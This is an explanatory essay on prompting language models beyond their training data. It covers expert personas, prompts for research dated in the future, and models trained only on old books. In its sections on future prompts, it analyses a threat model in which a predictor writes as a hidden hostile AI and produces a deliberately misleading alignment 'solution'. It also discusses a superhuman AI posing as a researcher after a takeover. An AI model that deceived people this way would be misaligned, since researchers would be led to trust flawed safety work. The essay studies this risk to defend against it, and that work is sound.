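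An experimenter could test whether a model can produce better text than any it was trained on by training it on text labelled from 1 to 8, withholding everything better, and asking for a 10. The scale would have to extend past the best training text, which rules out most of the measures used here. Toxicity can't fall below zero, and a program can't pass more than all of its tests. Competent authors already reach those limits, so a model that wrote better than all of them would get the same score.

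## Telling a model that it is an expert

Codex wrote better code after clean examples than after buggy ones, but the clean examples demonstrated skill. Many users only claim skill, by starting with a persona prompt such as "You are a world-class physicist". This line contains no physics, so any improvement comes from the claim about the author or from a side effect, such as a longer answer.

Early studies reported clear gains from such claims. Larger tests, which counted correct answers, found small gains, none at all, or losses.

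### The first favourable results

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz et al., 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompts asked which answer the model would choose "if you were" a certain person. For a computer science question, that person could be a computer science expert, an expert in another science, an expert in an unrelated field, or someone neutral. The model scored highest as an expert in the question's own subject, and higher as an expert in a related field than in an unrelated one.

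The researchers took the model's answer from its probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token, so the persona can't have helped by making the model write out more reasoning. But a phrase like "high school computer science expert" also names the question's subject. The neutral personas were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and an average person gets many exam questions wrong, so part of the gap may come from the neutral personas lowering the score. In high-school macroeconomics, where the model scored close to chance, the expert persona gave no clear advantage, as we would expect if a persona only brings out knowledge the model already has.

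*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used much longer personas. For each of 52,000 instructions, GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph describing a suitable expert and then answered the instruction as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and preferred the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23%.

The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108. Xu and colleagues say this may be a sign of thoroughness, but a judge biased toward longer answers would also prefer them. When they replaced the paragraph with a fixed sentence asking the model to imagine being an expert in the field, the answers averaged only 109 words.

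The paragraphs also supplied content for the answers. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the paragraph outlines a good answer by describing a physicist who understands protons, neutrons, electron shells, electromagnetic forces and the strong and weak nuclear forces. The expert's answer then explains that electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces hold the atom together, which the ordinary answer leaves out.

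*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same technique on reasoning benchmarks, where answers are right or wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 1%, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five (p = .21). This is consistent with GPT-4's preferences, because a fuller answer can be more appealing without being more accurate.

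### Accuracy with 162 personas

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of accuracy in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave 2,410 MMLU questions to nine open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They tried 162 personas, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Some prompts assigned the persona to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer").

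No persona did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, were insensitive to all 162 personas. Personas that matched the subject of the question, such as a lawyer for a legal question, got about four more answers right per thousand than those that didn't, a small but statistically significant difference.

Zheng and colleagues also scored each question using whichever persona answered it best, and accuracy rose significantly. Chance alone could produce such a rise. If each of 162 personas had an independent 5% chance of getting a hard question right, at least one would almost certainly do so (1 − 0.95¹⁶² ≈ 99.98%). Identifying the best persona for each question also requires the answer key. When the researchers trained classifiers to choose a persona in advance, most did only marginally better than choosing at random.

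Personas have some effect beyond the small effect of rewording a prompt. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. For every model and dataset, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. But these differences need not correspond to the personas' expertise. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or favourite colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

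*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) suggests why some researchers find gains from expert personas and others don't. Personas seem to help more with how a model responds than with what it can recall. Expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy in all four subject areas, and the shortest persona lowered it least. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores open-ended answers, long expert personas helped in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information. A "Safety Monitor" persona made a model refuse more attempts to misuse it.

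An answer that sounds more expert can be less reliable. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to real users' tasks with and without the personas the users had attached. It measures expert depth and, as a possible drawback, counts unsupported claims about the real world. A judge who looked only for depth might reward a model for inventing details.

### Separating the claim from the effort

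A persona can also raise accuracy by making the model write out more of its reasoning. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), role-play prompts beat both a plain prompt and the instruction "Let's think step by step" on most of 12 benchmarks. The paper describes role-play as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. If so, the gain comes from the written steps, and a prompt that produced the same steps without mentioning an expert should raise accuracy as much.

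To separate the two, we need results for a plain prompt, a prompt asking for steps, a prompt claiming expertise, and a prompt doing both. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports all four for six models on algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), science questions that need common sense (OpenBookQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). Its results give the following averages.

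| Prompt | Algebra | Science | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 61.5% | 72.4% | 67.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.2% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Expert role | 64.4% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Expert role and step-by-step reasoning | 64.0% | 66.3% | 70.7% |

Telling a model that it is an expert adds three or four points in algebra and one or two in trivia, and changes little in science. This is some evidence that the claim itself has an effect, though a model can still write out steps when the prompt doesn't include "think step by step". The comparison also favours the expert prompts, because Khan and colleagues report only the best-performing role and prompt position for each model and test.

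That choice also affects their headline result. Across 20 models and seven tests, the expert prompts beat the better of the two ordinary prompts about two-thirds of the time. For the open models, they compared the best of six expert prompts (two roles in three positions) with the better of two ordinary ones. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, an expert prompt would score highest 75% of the time.

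Formatting is another source of apparent gains. The largest improvement in the study was in algebra, where Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. The lower score is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but the model probably knew more algebra than that, since it solved about 85% of grade-school word problems. More likely, the scoring program often failed to find the chosen letter in the model's replies until the expert prompt changed their layout. On the science questions, the same model's score fell from 85.4% with a plain prompt to 51.4% with an expert one.

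### Claims of low ability

Claims of high ability have little effect, but claims of low ability might have more. The example of the novice and the expert gives a reason to expect this from a model that is already doing well. There, the heading "by an expert" multiplied the odds that the author was the expert by 2.5. Suppose a claim of low ability divides those odds by 2.5. The chance of a correct next line then changes as follows.

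| Initial weight on the expert | No claim | Claim of high ability | Claim of low ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 88.6% | 81.9% |

A model that starts with 95% of its weight on the expert gains two points from the high claim and loses almost five from the low one, although the claims are equally strong. A model that starts at 10% gains more than it loses. So if a trained assistant loses more from the low claim than it gains from the high one, it may just have little room to improve, and the difference would not show that it treats insults as stronger evidence than praise.

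Some experiments with older models fit this pattern. Salewski and colleagues told Vicuna to imagine being a person of a given age, then gave it ten turns to find and use whichever of two slot machines paid more on average. Its reward rose with the claimed age from 2 to 20 and did not change significantly from 20 to 60. The model answered only "1" or "2", so the younger personas made its choices worse and did not just simplify its vocabulary. The plateau could mean that the model had reached its own limit, or that it correctly predicted that a 60-year-old plays about as well as a 20-year-old.

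The same researchers found a much larger effect when ChatGPT described car models and an image classifier had to match each description to photographs. Descriptions written as a 2-year-old led to about 4% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for those written as a 20-year-old. Tone and performance are hard to separate in this task, because a toddler's account of the noise a car makes doesn't identify the car, even if ChatGPT knows enough to describe it accurately.

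Khan and colleagues found that replacing the word "expert" with "amateur" in their prompts lowered the score in all 18 combinations of six models and three tests, by an average of 4.5 points. Compared with prompts that gave only the role, adding "expert" raised the score by an average of 2.6 points and adding "amateur" lowered it by 1.9, so the results show no asymmetry in the predicted direction. The researchers had chosen the roles and positions that worked best with "expert", so the 2.6-point gain may be an overestimate.

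The clearest evidence against the asymmetry comes from newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak et al., 2026) tested three small reasoning models on 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to the A-levels that British students take at about 18. The prompt assigned one of six roles, from "You are a kindergarten student" to a university teacher. The table shows accuracy on all questions, then on those too advanced for the assigned role.

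| Model | All questions, no role | All questions, average of six roles | Too advanced for the role | Too advanced, told to answer "idk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 43.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Accuracy hardly changed from one role to another. The kindergartener role barely lowered it, and the university teacher role did not raise it. Two larger Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, gave the same result. The roles did affect the wording, which a judge model rated between 1.2 and 1.5 out of 2 for how well it suited the role.

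In the last column, the prompt told the model to reply "idk" to any question beyond its role. Two models then scored much lower, but an instruction to decline questions doesn't make a model less able to solve them.

Sarapat and colleagues lowered all three models' scores by giving them strict rules and starting each reply with prewritten text that reminded the model of its role. Accuracy on questions too advanced for the role fell by 35 to 56 points. For example, Qwen had solved an algebra problem by substitution while playing a kindergartener, but with the prewritten opening it wrote that the problem was "too hard for me" and gave no answer. OLMo also lost 37 points on questions that its role should have been able to answer. Without the reminder, OLMo seems to have rarely mentioned its role while working on a problem, based on the researchers' reading of its reasoning.

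Claims of low ability therefore lowered performance quite reliably in the older models, but made almost no difference to these reasoning models unless the prompt also included instructions for acting on the claim. The strongest commercial models of 2026 might respond differently from models this small.

### Claims of genius

No sound published study appears to have tested whether a claim of superhuman ability works better than an ordinary expert prompt. The nearest comparison is an informal one by Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing. It tried 12 role prompts with GPT-4-turbo on about 2,000 MMLU questions. One read "You are a genius-level Ivy League professor", and another called the model terrible, dumb, stupid and idiotic. A prompt containing two examples of step-by-step reasoning beat all 12. Even the genius prompt describes a human professor, and the training data includes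 writing by such professors.

When Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "top", the score fell in 16 of 18 cases, by an average of 2.6 points, the same as when they removed the word. Zheng and colleagues included roles such as "AI language model", which did slightly worse than roles from work or school. None of the roles was a superintelligence, though, so these results are indirect evidence.

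Exams such as MMLU are poorly suited to this question because, like most measures of code quality, they do little to distinguish a competent specialist from someone more capable. A better test would use problems that the model solves only occasionally with an expert prompt, say one time in ten. The expert and superhuman prompts would have to be equally long, since irrelevant detail alone can lower a score, and both would have to give the model the same amount of space for reasoning. Someone would also have to read the failed answers to distinguish wrong derivations from science fiction.

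### Why the claim does so little

One explanation is that post-training already makes the model answer about as well as it can. Training an assistant to be knowledgeable and helpful in effect puts "by an expert" in front of every reply. This explains why none of the 162 personas beat an empty prompt, but it also implies that the reasoning models should have done much worse when told they were in kindergarten, which they did not.

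It is also possible that personas change the tone of an answer but not the reasoning. The exam results of Sarapat and colleagues fit this well, as do the longer answers in *ExpertPrompting*. But it can't be true of every model, because personas changed which slot machine Vicuna chose and which exam answer it assigned the highest probability, and neither task involved writing text whose tone could change.

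The remaining explanation is that the claim is weak evidence about who will write the answer. At the top of a web page, "by a kindergartener" suggests that a child wrote the text below. In a conversation with an assistant, "You are a kindergartener" is a user's request, and the reply usually comes from an assistant playing a child, which still knows algebra. Similarly, people type "You are a world-class physicist" to chatbots, and the reply still comes from the same chatbot. The trivia site's web address worked better as a label because, in training, it had preceded text that really came from that site.

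This would explain why the reasoning models ignored claims in both directions, but none of these experiments tests it directly. Nearly all the models they measured for accuracy were post-trained, so the results can't show how a base model would treat the same claim. A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same exam, once under the heading "by a kindergartener" and once after the line "You are a kindergartener." If the explanation is right, the heading should lower the base model's score far more than the role line lowers the post-trained model's.

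## Prompts for research from the future

A user can write the opening of the document they want, with a title, a website and a date, instead of telling a model that it is an expert. Given the first lines of a research post dated 2050, a model might write the rest of the post, including discoveries that nobody has made yet.

Hubinger and colleagues use research on AI alignment, the problem of getting a capable AI system to do what its developers intend, as their example. A user might enter the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", or ask for a post from 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same difficulties with any equally hard task.

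### Two titles for one paper

They first prompted text-davinci-003, a post-trained GPT-3.5 model, with only the title, at temperature zero. It produced the claim that "there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem", followed by general remarks about defining a system's goals and including ethical considerations. This is a reasonable prediction. Nobody had solved the problem, so an article with that title would probably discuss what a solution might involve.

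They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which works on the problem. This time the model wrote in an introduction that the report "presents a full solution", with principles and strategies for designing AI systems.

The second output looks more like an attempt, but it only promises a solution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model may simply have predicted that an ARC report would claim more, and that they can't tell whether the text was the best the model could produce. Each result is the first sample they drew. They also tried davinci, a base model, which mostly repeated itself at temperature zero. An earlier example used a future date instead of ARC's name, but they removed it after further tests left them unsure that the date had a real effect.

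### Real futures and counterfactual presents

Given a prompt dated 2050, a model can predict how the world might change by then and what a researcher would write in that world. It can also predict a text from its own time with "2050" at the top, which Hubinger and colleagues call a counterfactual present. Only the first kind of prediction could contain discoveries that today's researchers have yet to make.

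Training favours the conclusion that a page dated 2050 was written before 2050, because every such page in the training data was, usually as fiction or a forecast. But the data also covers many years, and a model has no exact record of when its developers stopped collecting text. They may even have trained it on text up to 2021 and then fine-tuned it on text from 2022. It is therefore somewhat plausible that a page comes from slightly later than the rest of the data.

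Hubinger and colleagues guess that the models of the time mostly predicted counterfactual presents. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean its own time, even when they told it to write from a future date. They also showed text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted when the same text had an earlier date, even if the text gave no clue to the year.

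But the model's judgements were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic gains in midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. It missed these errors, so it wasn't weighing the evidence for a date very carefully and may just have been reacting to unfamiliar numbers. Hubinger and colleagues conclude only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

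Newer models also have trouble recognizing real text written after their training. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) report that current models, when asked whether a passage was fabricated, flagged invented news articles but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested how far a stated date changes a model's behaviour. They measured the model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to enter phrases such as "In 1960 there" for a range of years and find the year at which "was" became less likely than "is" or "will".

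They then told the models that the current year was a different year between 1900 and 2250. When asked the year, OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained to use a stated year, gave the new one 94.6% of the time. But the year implied by its verbs matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Among recent models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, the largest Qwen model's verbs matched the stated year 53% of the time, and every other model's verbs matched it less than 40% of the time.

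A model can report that it is 2050 and still choose verb tenses as if it were about 2023. If a stated date doesn't even change the tense, it probably hasn't led the model to work out what happened in the years between. Choosing a tense is very different from writing a research paper, though, and a model could in principle get the tense wrong and the science right.

### Stories about next year

Fiction about the future can still contain a good forecast. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested this in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data, according to OpenAI, ended in September 2021. For each of the main Academy Awards presented in March 2022, they asked 100 times for a direct prediction and 100 times for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. The table shows how often GPT-4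 named the real winner.

| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Both prompts listed the nominees, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time for the acting awards and 10% for Best Picture.

Much of the difference comes from refusals. Asked directly who would win Best Actor, GPT-4 made no prediction almost half the time and gave several names another 26% of the time. When it named one actor, it chose the winner, Will Smith, in 19 of 26 cases (73%). For Best Actress, it was right in about 22% of the direct answers that named one person, compared with 42% of the stories. Stories mainly made the model commit to an answer, though they may also have improved its choice. Committing doesn't guarantee accuracy, since 83%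 of GPT-3.5's stories gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons, who lost.

A score of 100 out of 100 is also suspicious. In September 2021 the earlier award ceremonies that usually indicate who will win hadn't happened yet, so no forecaster had good reason to be certain. The model may have been overconfident and happened to be right, or some later text may have reached its training data. Pham and Cunningham checked for such a leak by asking about 2022 basketball results and lottery numbers, which the models got wrong. This makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule out one about the Oscars.

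Both models refused to predict inflation when asked directly. When prompted to write a story in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US central bank, reads out the monthly figures, GPT-4 gave numbers closer to the inflation consumers expected in surveys than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt made the numbers lower and less accurate. The model had apparently extended existing opinion about the economy rather than predicting how a war would affect prices.

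These events were all at most about a year away, and for the Oscars the model only had to choose from a list. A discovery from 2050 would be much harder to predict, because the model would have no such list.

### Outweighing fiction, forgery and error

A model can weigh genuine texts against fakes in the same way as experts against novices, with each cue multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{cues})}{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{cues})}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{cue}_i\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{cue}_i\mid\text{fake})}$$

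The product assumes that the cues are independent. "Fake" here covers fiction, parody, forgery and errors, such as typing 2050 instead of 2005.

Suppose a genuine superhuman text is 10,000 times less likely beforehand than a fake, and a certain cue appears in 90% of genuine texts and 9% of fakes. Seeing that cue multiplies the odds that a text is genuine by 10. Four such cues multiply the odds by 10,000, which makes them even. These invented numbers illustrate how much evidence a prompt needs.

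| Cues in the prompt | Odds, genuine to fake | Chance that the text is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Two independent cues | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Four independent cues | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five independent cues | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Four cues that every forger copies | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Four cues, with one forger in ten copying all of them | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

With even odds, half of the samples would still be fakes. In the fifth row, every genuine text and every fake has the cue, so each cue leaves the odds unchanged. A future date, a famous name and a journal's layout are mostly cues like this because anyone can type them.

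The last row shows what happens when the cues aren't independent. Every genuine text has all four cues, nine forgers in ten use none, and the tenth is careful and uses all four. Each cue on its own is still ten times as common in genuine texts as in forgeries. But once the first cue has ruled out the careless forgers, the other three add no evidence, because the careful forger includes them too.

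Hubinger and colleagues suggest richer evidence, such as cryptographically signed statements in which known researchers endorse the solution. A valid signature is a good cue because a forger can't produce one without the signer's secret key. The prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored, would be similarly hard to forge. Anyone could check them by multiplying, so a page that contained them would be very strong evidence of an advanced author.

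The user can't write these things either, because nobody today can produce the details that would most clearly set a genuine text apart. The user can leave them out, and the model then has to average over what they might have been. But a page missing exactly the details that are hardest to fake also looks like a prompt.

Training data now contains many prompts that people wrote for language models, so a model may also predict that a strange page is one of them. The most likely continuation might then be more of the prompt, or the next entry in a collection of prompts. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably hide from a capable model that a text is a prompt. They hope that training will instead lead the model to answer as if the described page really existed. They think this is quite plausible but aren't sure how to bring it about.

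### Training a model to look ahead

A developer can also change the training to make future dates in prompts more meaningful, for example by training the model on text in order of date. At each point in training, the model has read only older text and is trained to predict what comes later. A prompt for next month's news would then resemble its training task.

This works less well for distant dates. If the texts are close together in time, the model is trained to predict only a short way ahead, and a model that predicts tomorrow's articles well may not be able to predict those of 2050. Leaving long gaps between the texts gives the model very few examples.

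Another way is to attach the true date and web address to every training document, much as Gao and colleagues did with the names of websites. A novelist can write "2050" at the top of a chapter published in 2020, but the date on the label is still 2020. Fiction writers and forgers therefore can't fake the label, as long as the developer never mislabels a training document. After training, the user can enter a false label, because the model has learned only from true ones.

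A label of 2050 is still outside the range of the training data, though, so the training loss doesn't determine how the model will treat it. The same is true of a rating of 3000 in a chess header. Hubinger and colleagues think it quite likely that a developer could train a model to generalize to future dates, but they tested neither method.

They also consider removing whatever in the training data makes the claim implausible. A model trained without text saying that alignment was unsolved might assign a higher probability to a full solution. However, the model might also learn to predict the filtering.

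### When the likeliest author is an AI

If a research paper is neither fiction nor forgery, its author could still be an AI rather than a human researcher. Hubinger and colleagues compare requests for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 such a game would most likely have come from exceptional human players, but in 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. As AI systems improve, excellent text will also become more likely to have an AI author.

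They give a small example from text-davinci-002. Given the title "The future of AI", it produced a bland article and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, it gave "Sophia". This is weak evidence, partly because post-training may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

The predicted AI might be hostile. An AI that wanted to influence people could publish an alignment "solution" designed to mislead them. If a predictor rates such an AI as the most likely source of a full solution, its output will be an attempt at the misleading version. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher trying hard to write what a malicious superintelligence would write. It can also happen when no such AI wrote any of the training data, because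 the predictor only has to treat one as a possible author.

Let p be the probability the model gives to a powerful, hostile AI already existing in secret, and q the probability of the prompt's contents if there is none. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could arrange for any observation to appear and would know what users were going to ask for. The contents are then nearly certain if it exists, and Bayes' rule gives

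$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

If p is one in a thousand, the result depends on how improbable a request the user makes.

| Probability of the prompt's contents without a hidden AI | Chance that the hidden AI is the source |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The AI becomes the more likely source once people are less likely to produce the requested text than the AI is to exist. More evidence against parody or error doesn't help, since a capable AI could supply that too. So even without a future date, requesting a full solution that appears today is risky, because people are so unlikely to produce one overnight.

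The assumption that the AI would produce exactly this text is strong. If only one hidden AI in a thousand would publish it, the break-even point falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this shift. Nobody can say where the break-even point lies for a real model. The argument also requires the model to predict well enough to weigh such remote possibilities consistently, and the model that accepted snow in July did not predict that well.

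A user could try to make AI authors less likely by describing a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or where a nuclear war has set back civilization but left some safety researchers at work. These events reduce the chance that anyone builds a powerful AI later, but not the chance that one already exists, and each makes the prompt less probable. A user could also set the scene in the past, before such systems were plausible. But a recent model's training data includes what really happened, so the model may treat the altered history as fiction.

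Splitting the work into small pieces also helps, because each prompt can ask for a modest advance that people could plausibly have made in a short period. But the user can't simply feed the results into the next prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight is less plausible than the same research after a year. Running many separate prompts also adds risk. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a user can expect about one such prediction in 100 runs.

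### Asking for less

A more modest approach is to request only what people could plausibly have written. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompting might safely bring out anything that a conceivable person or group could do. Beyond that point, they argue, a predictor has almost no way to explain the text except as the work of an AI. On this view, the method can help with research that is better than most experts' but can't safely produce work beyond all human ability.

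They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. A request for a complete solution may get the best that a weak model has to offer, but so might a smaller request, and the larger one raises the chance of an AI author for no benefit. The user should stay at what they call the capability elicitation frontier, where the request matches the most the model can actually do. They suggest the following procedure:

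1. List prompts that describe better and better work, and are therefore less and less probable.
2. Measure the quality of the output for each.
3. Stop at the point where quality no longer improves.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of research problems when the prompt names an ordinary paper, 35% when it names a prize-winning one, and 35% when it names a paper from 2050. The user should use the prompt with the prize-winning paper, since naming one from 2050 doesn't improve the results. Comparing prompts this way requires a reliable measure of quality, which is easier to get for mathematics than for alignment research.

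A weak model has no dangerous ability to bring out, so any prompt is safe. A stronger model may have abilities that careful prompting can bring out safely, up to the limit of what people could do. For a model well beyond that limit, Hubinger and colleagues know of no safe way to bring out everything it can do.

Critics object that the cautious approach could make matters worse. If careful prompting gets less out of a model than ordinary post-training does, a laboratory would need a larger model to get the same help with its research, and a larger model is more dangerous to build. Whether the cautious approach is safer overall depends on how much less capable a model is under careful prompting, which nobody appears to have measured.

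### How many bits imitation can buy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues more generally that predicting human researchers can provide only limited help. He imagines a future model, GPT-12, that assigns a 1-in-32 probability to humanity surviving the development of advanced AI on its current course. People would then need 5 bits of optimization to reach a good outcome. If someone prompts the model for one of Wentworth's posts from 2050, AI has taken over in most of the futures it predicts, so it may predict what a superhuman AI posing as him would write.

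The chance that such a post is genuine depends on how often each kind of future contains one, as well as on the 1-in-32 chance of a good future. If half of the good futures contain such a post and only one takeover future in a hundred does, the post is genuine 62% of the time. If the AI forges one in every takeover future, the figure falls to under 2%.

If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is as low as about one in a million (20 bits), most of the futures without a takeover involve something strange, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. Few of those futures have researchers working steadily for decades, so even a prompt that excluded a takeover would rarely lead to useful research.

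Wentworth also thinks a model has to generalize far enough from its data to write something new, but not so far that it correctly predicts a takeover. Nobody knows whether that range is wide enough to be useful.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the work on conditioning predictors, and several others replied, with one objection being that an improbable world need not be difficult to write about. Specifying the weather on 20 days, each equally likely to be wet or dry, also takes 20 bits, but describing those days takes no special skill. A user might choose weather that affects turnout in certain elections, so that politicians who favour strict regulation of AI win. This would make a hostile AI less likely without requiring brilliant work from the model.

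The model might instead infer that somebody had arranged the weather. If you walk into a room and find ten coins in a row, all heads, you conclude that a person probably laid them out, not that a 1-in-1,024 accident happened. The weather prompt helps only if it lowers the probability of a hostile AI faster than it makes the world itself look arranged.

Another reader suggested asking for the work of someone who had spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth answered that the training data contains posts from many years, so a model could learn how they change and continue the trend. But all of those posts come from our world, so a model can't learn from them how people write in a world that is safe from AI. The training data describes such a world only as people in ours imagine it.

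Other replies avoided prompts set in the distant future. A model that could imitate today's best researchers might run thousands of imitations in parallel, which would help even if none was better than the original. Or it could repeatedly predict one researcher on the same day, each time with written notes from the earlier rounds. That would allow a long chain of work in which an AI takeover matters only if it happens on that day. Hubinger and colleagues are less hopeful about such chains, because so many notes appearing in one morning is improbable and might lead the model to predict an AI author.

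Despite his objections, Wentworth considers predicting human researchers the best of the simple proposals for solving alignment. If a sufficiently capable model appeared next month and nobody could delay its release, he would prompt it for future alignment research. He would start with dates close to the present and read each output for warnings before asking for research from later dates.

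## Models trained only on old books

Nobody can grade a model's attempt at a research paper from 2050, because the real papers don't exist yet. We can avoid this problem by ending the model's training text at a past date. A model trained only on text from before 1931 has never seen the work of authors from 1936, but we have their papers and patents and can compare its attempts with them.

Such a test also sets a standard that we know is reachable, because at least one person has met it. Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915, when he could have read only what people had written by then. When we ask a model for superhuman research, we don't know whether the task can be done.

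*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model playing a banker in 1928 might never mention the crash of 1929 but still advise a client to sell. Researchers have therefore started to train "vintage" models from scratch on old text. One example is Ranke-4B, which *History LLMs* describes as a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text from 1913 or earlier.

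### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

To measure the effect of the old text, talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

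Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old books cover and from poor transcription. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to read every text from a scan. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the word "everything" appears as "everytliinff". In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would spoil the experiment. So when talkie fails at something, the cause may be garbled text rather than a limit on what a model can learn from writers of the time.

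Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. All results so far therefore come from models far weaker than the best modern ones.

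### Later facts in the training text

Testing whether a model can make a discovery only works if the discovery isn't in its training data. Later text can get in when a library catalogue misdates a modern book, or when a new edition of an old book adds an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger talkie has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

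Even a very good filter would let through a lot of later writing. If it missed only 0.01% of 260 billion tokens, 26 million tokens would remain, about as much as 200 long books.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a model called TypewriterLM, measures leakage by asking models about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A wrong answer is little evidence against one unless the model can also answer questions about earlier events, since a model that had learned no history would get it wrong too. A correct answer about an earlier event may still come from a modern account of it.

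Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer questions using examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its replies, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. The base model is therefore better to test for discoveries.

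Leaks make a model look more capable than it is, so they cast doubt on its successes but not its failures.

### How surprising the next century is

A vintage model can also forecast events that have since happened. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", with surprise defined as bits of log loss per byte of text. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

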